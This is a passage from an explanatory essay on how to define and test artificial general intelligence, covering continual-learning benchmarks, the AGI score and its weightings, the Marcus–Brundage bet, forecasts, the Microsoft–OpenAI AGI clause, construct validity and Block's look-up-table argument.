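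One agent, HippoRAG-v2, retrieves records of its past work. On programming tasks, a short warm-up with helpful tasks raised its score on the probe by about 17 points. With mostly interfering experience, its later attempts averaged only 7 points above its first, so it had lost about 10 of the 17 points. An agent can therefore benefit from experience and still forget more than half of what it gained. Another agent, AutoSkill, raised average performance on programming from 70.2 to 73.9 percent when most of the experience was helpful, but slightly lowered it on tool use, from 42.8 to 42.4 percent. In a preliminary study on another benchmark, Yang and colleagues found that changing the order of the tasks could change the agents' ranking, so a tester should average over several orders.

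*Continual Learning Exam* has the most realistic tasks of the three. It consists of 120 series of five assignments, such as maintaining a chip design, and an agent must pass each assignment to unlock the next. The model's weights stay fixed, but the agent can keep notes and skills throughout. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, passed 42.2 percent of the assignments with one attempt at each and 47.7 percent when it could revise its work after feedback. It completed 28 of the 120 series.

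These figures measure how well the agent works, but not how much it learns. With feedback, Opus 5 passed 86 percent of the first assignments. Of the later assignments it unlocked, it passed 66, 69, 85 and 70 percent at the next four levels. These pass rates are not a learning curve, because Opus 5 reached the later levels only in series it could handle, and later assignments have to satisfy more criteria. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that isolating the effect of retained knowledge would require comparing the agent with agents whose memory the tester resets before each series.

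Its running times do show that speed is a separate property. With feedback, GPT-5.6-Terra passed 33.2 percent of the assignments in 20 hours, while Gemini 3.7 Flash, running in different software, took 102 hours to pass 33.7 percent.

None of the three papers tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5, and newer models may use memory better. Anthropic listed memory among the improvements when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. According to the blog post *Claude Fable 5*, the announcement reported that the same memory helped Fable 5 three times as much as it helped Opus 4.8. That suggests rapid progress in using stored experience, but we can't tell from a ratio how large either improvement was.

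### A specification for learning in real time

One test uses an invented skill, assigning repair requests at a fictional hospital. Each request goes to one of ten teams, according to 30 house rules that the system never sees. During practice, the system is told after each request which team was correct.

| Parameter | Rule |
|---|---|
| System under test | The developer hands over the whole system, including its memory software, before an outsider writes the house rules. |
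| Practice | Five sessions on five consecutive days, with 40 requests in each. |
| Learning curve | One minute after each session, a copy of the system sorts 400 new requests without feedback. The tester then deletes the copy. |
| Learning during use | After the fifth session, the score is at least 40 points higher than that of a copy that never practised. |
| Sample efficiency | That score is at least as high as the median of 50 adults who had the same practice and could take notes. |
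| Retention | A week later, after 500 requests from a fictional library with different rules, the hospital score has fallen by no more than 10 points. |
| Old skills | The average score on 400 ordinary office tasks falls by no more than 5 points between the start of practice and the retest. |
| Storage | The system may change its weights and write notes or programs, up to one gigabyte in total. Every session starts with an empty conversation, and no person edits what the system stores. |

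Suppose a system scores 35, 52, 66, 75 and 82 percent after the five sessions, while the copy without practice scores 12 percent and the median adult scores 70. A week later, the system scores 76 percent, and its score on office tasks has fallen from 91 to 90. This system passes every part of the test. A system that learns only overnight would score about 12 percent one minute after the first session, even if it scored 35 percent the next morning. The tester should publish a separate verdict on each property because a buyer may find overnight learning acceptable.

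The library requests matter more than the week. Notes saved in a file don't fade with time, but similar work can lead a system to overwrite them or apply the wrong ones. The check on old skills is also necessary for systems with fixed weights, because misleading notes can make a system worse at work it could already do, as they may have done to some agents in PATH-Bench.

The storage limit can affect the result. In another experiment, when Lopez-Paz and Ranzato let GEM store 5,120 old images instead of 200, its final accuracy rose from 49 to 65 percent. One gigabyte is more than enough to store 200 repair requests, but it leaves room for a system that stores what it learns in extra weights.

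Chance can affect the verdict too. With 400 requests in each test, a system that had really lost 5 points would appear to have lost more than 10 about 4 percent of the time. One set of house rules might also happen to suit a particular system, so the tester should repeat the whole test with several sets.

A tester who agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues about contortions could run a second version in which the system can change its weights but can't keep files. The hospital's rules would also fit on a page, which favours systems that take notes. To check whether notes work only for skills that are easy to write down, a tester could choose a skill that is hard to put into words, such as telling ten invented musical instruments apart by sound.

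## Do scorecards, bets and contracts pin the criteria down?

Each test described so far covers one criterion. To judge general intelligence as a whole, someone has to combine many results and decide how much each one counts. Researchers have done this to track progress. Microsoft and OpenAI needed a verdict because the rights to OpenAI's technology depended on it.

### The AGI score

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. To make this measurable, they took ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human intelligence behind most modern IQ tests. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a system that scores all 100 counts as an AGI.

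| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around flights and a meeting | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
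| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone it met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a drawn maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Tell whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The list of abilities makes the definition much more precise. Psychologists settled on it before the arguments about GPT-5, and Aguilera Briones points out that a developer can't quietly drop an ability after finding that its system lacks it. But the theory describes people, and it doesn't determine how to adapt a human test for a machine, how many points each ability is worth or who certifies the result. Aguilera Briones adds that the definition leaves unclear whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when someone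 prompts it.

The grading also requires judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues provide descriptions of tasks, not a dataset, and a human grader tries the tasks on a system and awards the points. The grader can rephrase the questions or use the best tests available at the time, which is an advantage over a fixed benchmark, but a system has no single official score. If one grader gives one point more than another on each of the ten abilities, their totals will differ by ten points.

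It is also unclear what a well-educated adult would score, even though the standard is named after well-educated adults. Burnell and colleagues complain that efforts of this kind lack robust comparisons with people. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 points represent someone who has mastered every area tested, which is more than they would expect of everyone with a degree. The tests include calculus and musical judgement, so many graduates would presumably score below 100.

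Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. Knowledge, literacy and mathematics supply 29 of GPT-5's 57 points. Suppose someone thinks that these three abilities mostly reflect training data, halves their weight and spreads the freed 15 percent evenly over the other seven. The three now supply 14.5 points. The other seven used to supply 28 points, but each now counts for about 12.14 percent of the total instead of 10, so they supply 34:

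(29 × 0.5) + (28 × 1.214) = 48.5

GPT-5's score falls by 8.5 points although the model has not changed. It would score 100 if mathematics had all the weight and 0 if long-term storage did.

However, GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no choice of weights could put it behind. A system with full marks on every ability would also score 100 whatever the weights. As long as every ability has some weight, the weights therefore can't change whether a system counts as AGI under this definition. They do change how close to AGI it appears to be, which is what people usually quote the score to show.

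### Averages that punish weakness

Adding up the points assumes that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that general intelligence requires adequate competence in every essential ability, much as the weakest part of a machine limits what the whole machine can do. Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

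average = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Each *s* is the score on one ability, as a percentage, and *p* determines how much a weak ability lowers the result. When *p* is 1, the result is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product. When *p* is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which a low score reduces even more. For a system with two abilities, scoring 90 and 10, these three averages are 50, 30 and 18.

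GPT-5's geometric mean is 0 because a single zero score makes the whole product zero. Fourati reports 16 percent only because the calculation replaces zeros with a millionth of full marks. A replacement a thousand times smaller would give about 8 percent, and a replacement of 1 percent of full marks would give about 39 percent. Fourati's preferred measure averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-5 scores 24 percent and GPT-4 scores 7 percent, but these scores also depend on the replacement for zero.

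Fourati supports the 24 percent figure by noting that GPT-5 scored between 10 and 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24 than to 57. This is weak evidence because ARC-AGI-2 tests one kind of reasoning. Later models have scored over 90 percent on it, and those scores don't measure their memory or how well they process sound.

Henry Molaison's case also counts against such a strict rule. After brain surgery in 1953 he could form almost no new lasting memories, but he still scored above average on IQ tests. A geometric mean would score someone with no long-term storage zero for general intelligence. An ordinary average would deduct at most ten points, which seems too few for such a serious disability. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point about a hypothetical system that scores 90 but has no long-term storage, and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

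In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the published figures can't show how near today's best models are to AGI.

### Levels and profiles

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework from researchers at Google DeepMind, rates a system's performance and breadth separately instead of combining them into a single total. Most of the performance levels are percentiles of skilled adults. A competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an expert system the 90th and a virtuoso system the 99th, while a superhuman system outperforms everyone. A narrow chess program can therefore rate as superhuman while a general chatbot may fall below the competent level.

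Two people can use these levels to agree about a system's abilities even if they disagree about whether to call it AGI. But the levels don't specify which tasks a system must perform to count as general, so people who choose different tasks can rate the same chatbot differently.

Burnell and colleagues' 2026 framework fills part of this gap with its ten faculties. It compares the system with people on each faculty separately and presents the results as a profile, so nobody has to decide how much memory is worth relative to reasoning. However, testers still have to decide how to weight the tasks within a faculty such as memory when they combine the results into one score. Burnell and colleagues mention simple aggregation and statistical models of the system's capabilities as possible methods, but don't prescribe one.

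DeepMind's ten faculties also differ from the ten abilities in the AGI score. DeepMind has separate faculties for attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking), but none for general knowledge, literacy or mathematics, which supplied half of GPT-5's points on the AGI score. Although both lists come from research on human cognition, a system that owes its score mainly to wide reading would probably look less general on DeepMind's list.

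The profiles in the 2026 paper describe hypothetical systems, partly because good tests don't yet exist for several faculties. When Burnell and colleagues announced the framework, Google launched a contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

### A bet on ten tasks

The terms of a bet have to settle who wins. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage set out the terms of their bet. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, and Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027.

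If Brundage wins, Marcus donates $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage donates $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If only the money mattered, Brundage would have to be over 91 percent sure of winning for this to be a good bet. However, both have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the winner gains only the right to choose a charity.

| Task | What is easy to check | What the judges have to decide |
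|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film | Whether the summary invents events | Whether the system knows when to laugh |
| 2. Understand a new novel | Answers about the plot | Whether it grasps what the text only implies |
| 3. Write short biographies and obituaries | Invented facts | Whether they match the quality of the New York Times |
| 4. Learn almost any new video game within hours | Time taken and puzzles solved | Which games are enough for "almost any" |
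| 5. Write legal briefs | Invented cases | Whether the briefs are persuasive |
| 6. Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | The length, and any bugs found | When to stop looking for bugs |
| 7. Write books | Very little | Whether they are "Pulitzer-caliber" |
| 8. Write screenplays | Very little | Whether they are "Oscar-caliber" |
| 9. Make scientific discoveries | Often, whether the result is correct | Whether they are "paradigm-shifting" and "Nobel-caliber" |
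| 10. Translate published proofs into formal language | Whether a computer accepts the proof | Whether the formal theorem means the same as the original |

The last task is the most precise. Marcus and Brundage first asked for "arbitrary proofs", but softened this after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. Under a clarification, success on all 20 of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics would count. The papers may rely only on theorems and definitions that are in existing formal libraries, or that someone can trace back to those libraries by reading at most *N* further pages. The published terms list *N* as "TBA", so even this task is not fully specified. The standard is also demanding, since a system with a 95 percent chance of translating each paper correctly would get all 20 right only 36 percent of the time.

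"Oscar-caliber" is much less definite, since two careful judges could read the same screenplay and disagree about whether it qualifies. The judges could mix a machine's screenplays with recently nominated ones and ask professional readers to rank them without knowing who wrote which, but the terms don't require this.

Brundage can't win without a judgement of this kind. Marcus and Brundage expect ordinary adults to manage the first four tasks and human experts the next two. Even if AI manages all six, Brundage needs at least two of the last four. Only one of those is proof translation, so judges would have to consider at least one book, screenplay or discovery good enough. Marcus, however, could win without such a judgement if AI still failed enough of the first six tasks, for example by inventing legal cases, writing buggy code and struggling with new games.

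The judges have broad discretion over everything else. They can consult anyone, take months to decide and assess how general the successful systems are. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but some tailoring to each task is allowed. The resources used have to be modest, with a suggested limit of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. Marcus and Brundage want to know what is technically feasible, so a task that no system has attempted because it would be unprofitable can still count. The judges would then have to estimate what a team could have achieved within the limit.

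Both men agree that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality. Failure would show much less, because hardly any human could do eight of them either.

### Where the tasks stand in late 2026

After GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. gleem drew attention to his post in *On Progress Toward AGI*, on a physics forum, where another participant quoted the remark. The remark includes no reasons for any of the tasks, so readers can't tell from it whether Marcus thinks AI can't follow the plot of a novel or only that nobody has demonstrated it to his satisfaction. The same is true of the tasks on films, obituaries, legal briefs, code, books and screenplays.

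There is more evidence on video games. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18 percent on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Astra then scored 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on the harness. But these small grid games are a poor sample of "almost any new video game", so a judge would have to read the task generously to accept them as sufficient.

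The tenth task may be close to complete. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, an internal model produced the proof and Astra then formalised and verified it.

A system that can formalise a proof this difficult can probably translate most ordinary papers too. But Marcus and Brundage's test requires 20 published proofs, and this evidence covers only one new proof. Their judges could accept it anyway or ask for the 20 papers.

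The same proof is harder to classify under the ninth task. Solving the Navier–Stokes problem would be a major discovery, but there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and a judge might not count mathematics as science or a proof as "paradigm-shifting". The task also allows "little or no human involvement". Judges could agree on how much people had helped a model and still disagree about whether that was too much.

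AGI Society also stresses that one system's abilities are not evidence of another's. OpenAI says that a more capable model than Astra produced the Navier–Stokes proof, and that Astra only formalised and verified it. If different systems excel at different tasks, Brundage may have eight successes and still face a dispute over whether they amount to one general intelligence.

In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning. They thought some of the individual tasks were much easier, giving AI a 90 percent chance of translating arbitrary proofs before 2030 and a 99 percent chance of reliably answering questions about novels. These forecasts are too old to tell us much about where the bet stands now.

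People can dispute even predictions that seem straightforward. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster scores ten predictions about AI and finds that one about a mathematics journal, which had seemed clearly settled, was more ambiguous.

### Forecasts of AGI itself

Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, also asks when the first general AI system will arrive. Its main question has required a single system to do four things:

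- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges who are trying to expose the machine can send it text, images and audio
- assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, using suitable robotic hardware
- score at least 75 percent on every subject in a large multiple-choice exam, and 90 percent on average
- solve at least 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt

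The exam and the programming problems have exact thresholds, but they no longer pose much difficulty for the best models. So the date depends mainly on the Turing test, whose result varies with the skill of the judges, and on the model car. Marcus and Brundage deliberately excluded physical tasks, as did Hendrycks and colleagues. Slow progress in robotics could delay AGI by Metaculus's definition without affecting the bet or the AGI score.

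An easier Metaculus question, about "weakly general" AI, shows how a precise condition can become outdated. It requires a good result on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from a system with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. The limit was meant to stop developers from training a system heavily on past exams. But developers now train models on so much of the internet that almost any leading model's training data probably includes more than ten, so a strict judge would have to reject the model however good it was at mathematics.

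*Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a review of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's predictions, lists several forecasts of when AGI will arrive. In February 2026, about 2,000 Metaculus forecasters gave it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033. Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, gave it about a 28 percent chance by 2030, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave it about 50 percent by the same year. Two forecasters could agree about everything that will happen and still give different dates, because only one of them requires AGI to be able to assemble a model car.

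Forecasts can differ widely when nearly the same event is described in two ways. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

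An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. The researchers who were asked about occupations had first considered particular ones, including one they expected to be among the last automated, which may have made the obstacles more vivid and led them to give later dates. Neither date can be taken as the profession's settled opinion, because the researchers' expectations depended on how the question described the event. A more exact definition of the event would not have helped much with this.

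In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks such as FrontierMath than people who expected it later. Epoch AI notes that the two expectations don't have to go together, since someone could expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but think they reveal little about progress towards general intelligence. Asking for both forecasts helps to distinguish that person from someone who expects slow progress.

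### The clause in Microsoft's contract

For several years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were due to end when OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) collects the public wording in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI announced it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner.

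The charter's definition conveys an ambition but would be hard to enforce, because it doesn't specify how to count work, which humans to compare with or who decides. A mistake could also be expensive, because OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft from denying it.

In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft contained a financial test. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. The test makes commercial sense, since Microsoft would keep its rights until the technology could pay what its investors were due, but it has little to do with intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also generate billions. A company could also build a general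 intelligence and give it away, without making the profits the test requires.

The figure was also less precise than it looked, because the reported test was whether the company's systems had the ability to make $100 billion, not whether the company had already made it, which an accountant could check. Somebody would have had to predict future sales, costs and competition, and the two companies had opposite interests in the prediction.

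In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The panel meant that OpenAI would no longer judge its own claim, and the date limited how long a dispute over those rights could matter. The panel would still need a definition to apply. In February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged, but they did not state it.

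OpenAI and Microsoft revised the agreement again on 27 April 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft will no longer pay OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI will continue to pay Microsoft a share through 2030, at the same percentage and up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives the percentage as 20 and notes that the companies did not disclose the cap. The announcement doesn't mention the AGI clause, but Willison concludes from the wording that the clause no longer applies.

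The companies thus made their agreement precise by replacing AGI with dates, a percentage and a cap. Five months later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there." AGI Society points out that he gave no definition or test. A formal declaration by OpenAI would have sent the question to the panel under the 2025 agreement, but under the terms announced in April, no payment or licence depended on whether he was right.

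## Does passing a test show that the criterion is met?

If a system passes the hospital test for learning in real time, anyone can check that it sorted the repair requests correctly, but the criterion covers far more than repair requests. Whether a pass justifies concluding that the system meets the criterion depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the property people take it to measure.

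Psychologists had this problem long before AI researchers did, because they had no better instrument to check a new intelligence test against. The classic treatment is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). As Dell and Rambachan explain, it proposed checking a test indirectly, through a "nomological network" of predictions about what the construct should be associated with, what it should be distinct from and how stable it should be across settings. No single result validates the test, but each successful prediction rules out some other explanation of the scores. If a prediction fails, either the test or the theory may be wrong.

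### Four kinds of evidence

Content evidence shows whether the tasks cover the whole construct. For example, AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, point out that a benchmark built from these questions would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

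Convergent evidence is agreement between tests of the same construct. If two benchmarks both measure whether models refuse harmful requests, they should rank the models in roughly the same order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found that refusal benchmarks often don't, and that some pairs have correlations near or below zero. Either some of the benchmarks are bad or "refusal" means several different things.

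Discriminant evidence shows that a test doesn't mainly measure something else. One question in BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, describes Maria and John going to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that models' accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with their results on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

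Predictive evidence shows whether scores predict performance outside the test. In 2025 Science News described a study in which GPT-4 seemed to diagnose patients better than physicians, and more detailed research in which comparable models did far worse than doctors under realistic conditions. Those models are now old, but newer models' exam results need the same check. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated none of them highly on whether its findings would carry over to real use.

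Cronbach and Meehl listed content and predictive validity as types separate from construct validity. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced the convergent and discriminant checks in 1959. Researchers now commonly treat content validity, predictive validity and these two checks as evidence about what a score means.

### A common factor in the scores

When psychologists give many different tests to many people, those who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. A single number for each person, called the common factor, accounts for much of the variation in scores. Language models' scores show a similar pattern, which makes it hard to get discriminant evidence, meaning evidence that a test measures one particular ability rather than another.

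Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks for reasoning often agreed with benchmarks for knowledge about as closely as they agreed with one another. Of the four capabilities, only summarisation could be distinguished from the others by how closely its benchmarks agreed.

They also tried to predict whether a model would answer a particular question correctly. For each pair of benchmarks, they first gave every model a single ability score, then a separate score for each benchmark. They measured the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Separate scores improved the predictions by only 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. On these benchmarks, a separate knowledge score therefore adds little information to a reasoning score.

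Part of the agreement between benchmarks in how they rank models comes from how the benchmarks are built. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing an answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as testing the same concept did. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark ranked the models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like refusal benchmarks with free-form answers.

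A 2023 analysis by Ryan Burnell and others found three factors in the scores of 29 language models: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The number of factors depends partly on which models and tasks researchers include, so the claim that there is a single factor is too strong. But there is good evidence that scores on different capability benchmarks rise and fall together.

The factor may not be a general ability. Among children aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet also know more words and run faster, because all three increase with age. The open models that Desai and colleagues tested range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Larger models usually also receive more training data, so scale could produce a common factor even if the abilities had little else in common. One could check this by comparing models of the same size and amount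 of training.

A common factor also reflects only the differences among the systems tested. If no model could remember anything from one day to the next, all of them would score zero on a memory test, and that test would have no influence on the factor. Desai and colleagues used only tasks that a model completes in a single turn, so their data contain no evidence about learning over days or exploring an unfamiliar game. A model could therefore have the highest factor score and still lack an ability that every person has.

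A safer name for the factor would be "general skill at short text tasks." The broader name would be justified if the factor predicted success at unfamiliar work of other kinds better than a model's size alone does. Even then, the factor would only rank systems, and somebody would still have to decide how much of it an AGI needs.

### What benchmark makers report

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark makers provide evidence of validity. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts read the remaining papers, kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

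| Finding | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave a definition that is widely agreed | about 41% |
| Gave any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

About 59 percent of those reviewed lacked an agreed definition, either because they gave none or because the one they gave is contested. 46.6 percent gave no evidence of validity. The reviewers were generous about what counted as evidence, since they accepted an author's suggestion that a design better captured what users want.

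A benchmark can be valid even if its makers never argue that it is, so these figures don't show that half of all benchmarks are bad. They also leave out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper. And the experts sometimes disagreed about whether a benchmark's validity was well supported. When two of them reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

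A benchmark can go wrong in more ways when it tests agents, which carry out long tasks instead of answering questions. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) distinguishes three possible sources of error: the tasks, the simulated people or surroundings that the agent deals with, and the grading. In one study Caban cites, an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of a benchmark's airline-booking tasks. In another, agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer.

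Grading is the least examined of the three. Suppose two graders each mark 90 percent of an agent's answers as correct, but choose them at random. They will still agree on 82 percent of the answers, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If two graders with the same 90 percent rate agree on 85 percent of the answers, that is hardly better than chance, and a statistic that corrects for chance would be only about 0.17. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no such statistic. That isn't always a fault, since grading by a program that applies a fixed rule doesn't involve a second grader. Caban also chose the papers deliberately rather than at random, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

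Caban adds that the losses compound. If tasks, simulation and grading preserve 70, 80 and 75 percent of the valid signal, only 42 percent remains. Caban rightly presents this as a heuristic. Nobody has shown how to measure "valid signal" as a percentage or that the three losses are independent.

### How much a pass should change one's mind

Suppose that, before a test, someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a system meets a criterion. Systems that meet it pass 95 percent of the time, and systems that don't meet it pass 5 percent of the time. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a system that passes meets the criterion is

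(0.3 × 0.95) ÷ (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.89

Now suppose developers train their systems for the test. If 300 of 1,000 systems meet the criterion, and half of the other 700 pass anyway, then 350 systems pass without meeting it.

| | Meet the criterion and pass | Don't meet it but pass | Share of passing systems that meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training for the test | 285 | 35 | 89% |
| Training for the test | 285 | 350 | 45% |

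The test and the score are the same in both rows. In the second row, a pass raises the probability that the system meets the criterion from 30 to 45 percent, but even a system that passes is more likely than not to lack the ability. Failure is informative in both rows, since a system that fails has only a 2 percent chance of meeting the criterion in the first and a 4 percent chance in the second.

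Readers seldom know which row applies to a given result. OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to its data while developing o3, according to Science News. Branford and Kraft add that the benchmark's makers had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on it. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke the agreement, but someone who thought the two rows equally likely should put the chance that a passing system meets the criterion at about 60 percent, not 89. In Branford and Kraft's other, clearer example, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said the company's team had "fudged a little bit" the results for Llama 4 by using different models for different benchmarks.

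Developers can also unintentionally make a test less informative. Bean and colleagues note that when many teams work on one benchmark, the methods that survive are those that suit it. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that even carefully built fixed datasets can become open to overfitting as training data comes to target them.

To reduce the uncertainty, a tester can estimate the false-pass rate by running the test on systems that she knows lack the ability, such as an agent that does nothing or one trained only on similar tasks. She can also give a second test that nobody could have prepared for. If a system with a 45 percent chance of meeting the criterion passes a second test with the same 5 percent false-pass rate as the first, the probability rises to 94 percent. This assumes that the two tests don't share a weakness, so passing two puzzle benchmarks in the same format is much weaker evidence.

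A system can also fail a poor test despite having the ability the test is meant to measure. OpenAI traced its model's low score on ARC-AGI-3 partly to settings that discarded the model's reasoning. Many systems that meet the criterion would fail a test with that defect, so failing it would not be strong evidence that a system doesn't meet the criterion.

### Block's look-up table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that no amount of behaviour can establish intelligence. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place within an hour and store them all in a machine. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would pass any one-hour Turing test, but it only looks up replies. Block concluded that whether behaviour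 is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

One objection to Block's argument is that nobody could build his machine. Suppose the judge has just two sensible choices for each word she types. After 270 words, there are 2²⁷⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block anticipated this objection and answered that the machine only has to be possible in principle, because his argument concerns what intelligence is.

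Both sides can be right. If the machine is conceivable, intelligence doesn't consist in passing a conversation test. But a tester can be certain that the real system in front of her doesn't contain Block's table. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in 2007 that, with a modest assumption about how much a machine can store, passing a long enough conversation test is good evidence of intelligence even if it doesn't define it.

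The reply that a look-up table would be too large to build works only if the judge has a huge number of possible questions. A table for a fixed test can be tiny. ARC Prize's program for replaying human solutions to the public ARC-AGI-3 games is a real example of such a table.

A second reply is to use novel tasks. If an outsider invents the tasks after the developer has frozen the system, the developer can't have stored the answers. Together, the two replies rule out look-up for real systems, because a table large enough to cover unforeseen tasks wouldn't fit in the universe. Novel tasks alone don't refute Block, whose imaginary table already contains every task anyone could invent.

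Unpublished tasks can prevent a model from looking up the answers, but it may still pass without the ability the tester has in mind. It may hold millions of partial solutions and combine them well enough to handle most new puzzles in a familiar style. Studies that ask for the rule as well as the answer have found models solving puzzles by unintended shortcuts. Tasks therefore need to be new in kind as well as unpublished, and a tester who cares how a model solves them has to examine its method directly.

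How much Block's argument matters depends on the criterion. "Works across environments without retraining" describes what a system does, so a lookup table that handled every environment would meet it. The table would also behave as if it were learning, but nothing in it would change, so people who think learning requires a lasting change would deny that it meets "learns in real time". The argument applies most strongly to "learns abstractions", if that means the system contains something that different cases share.

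### Residual gaps and moving goalposts

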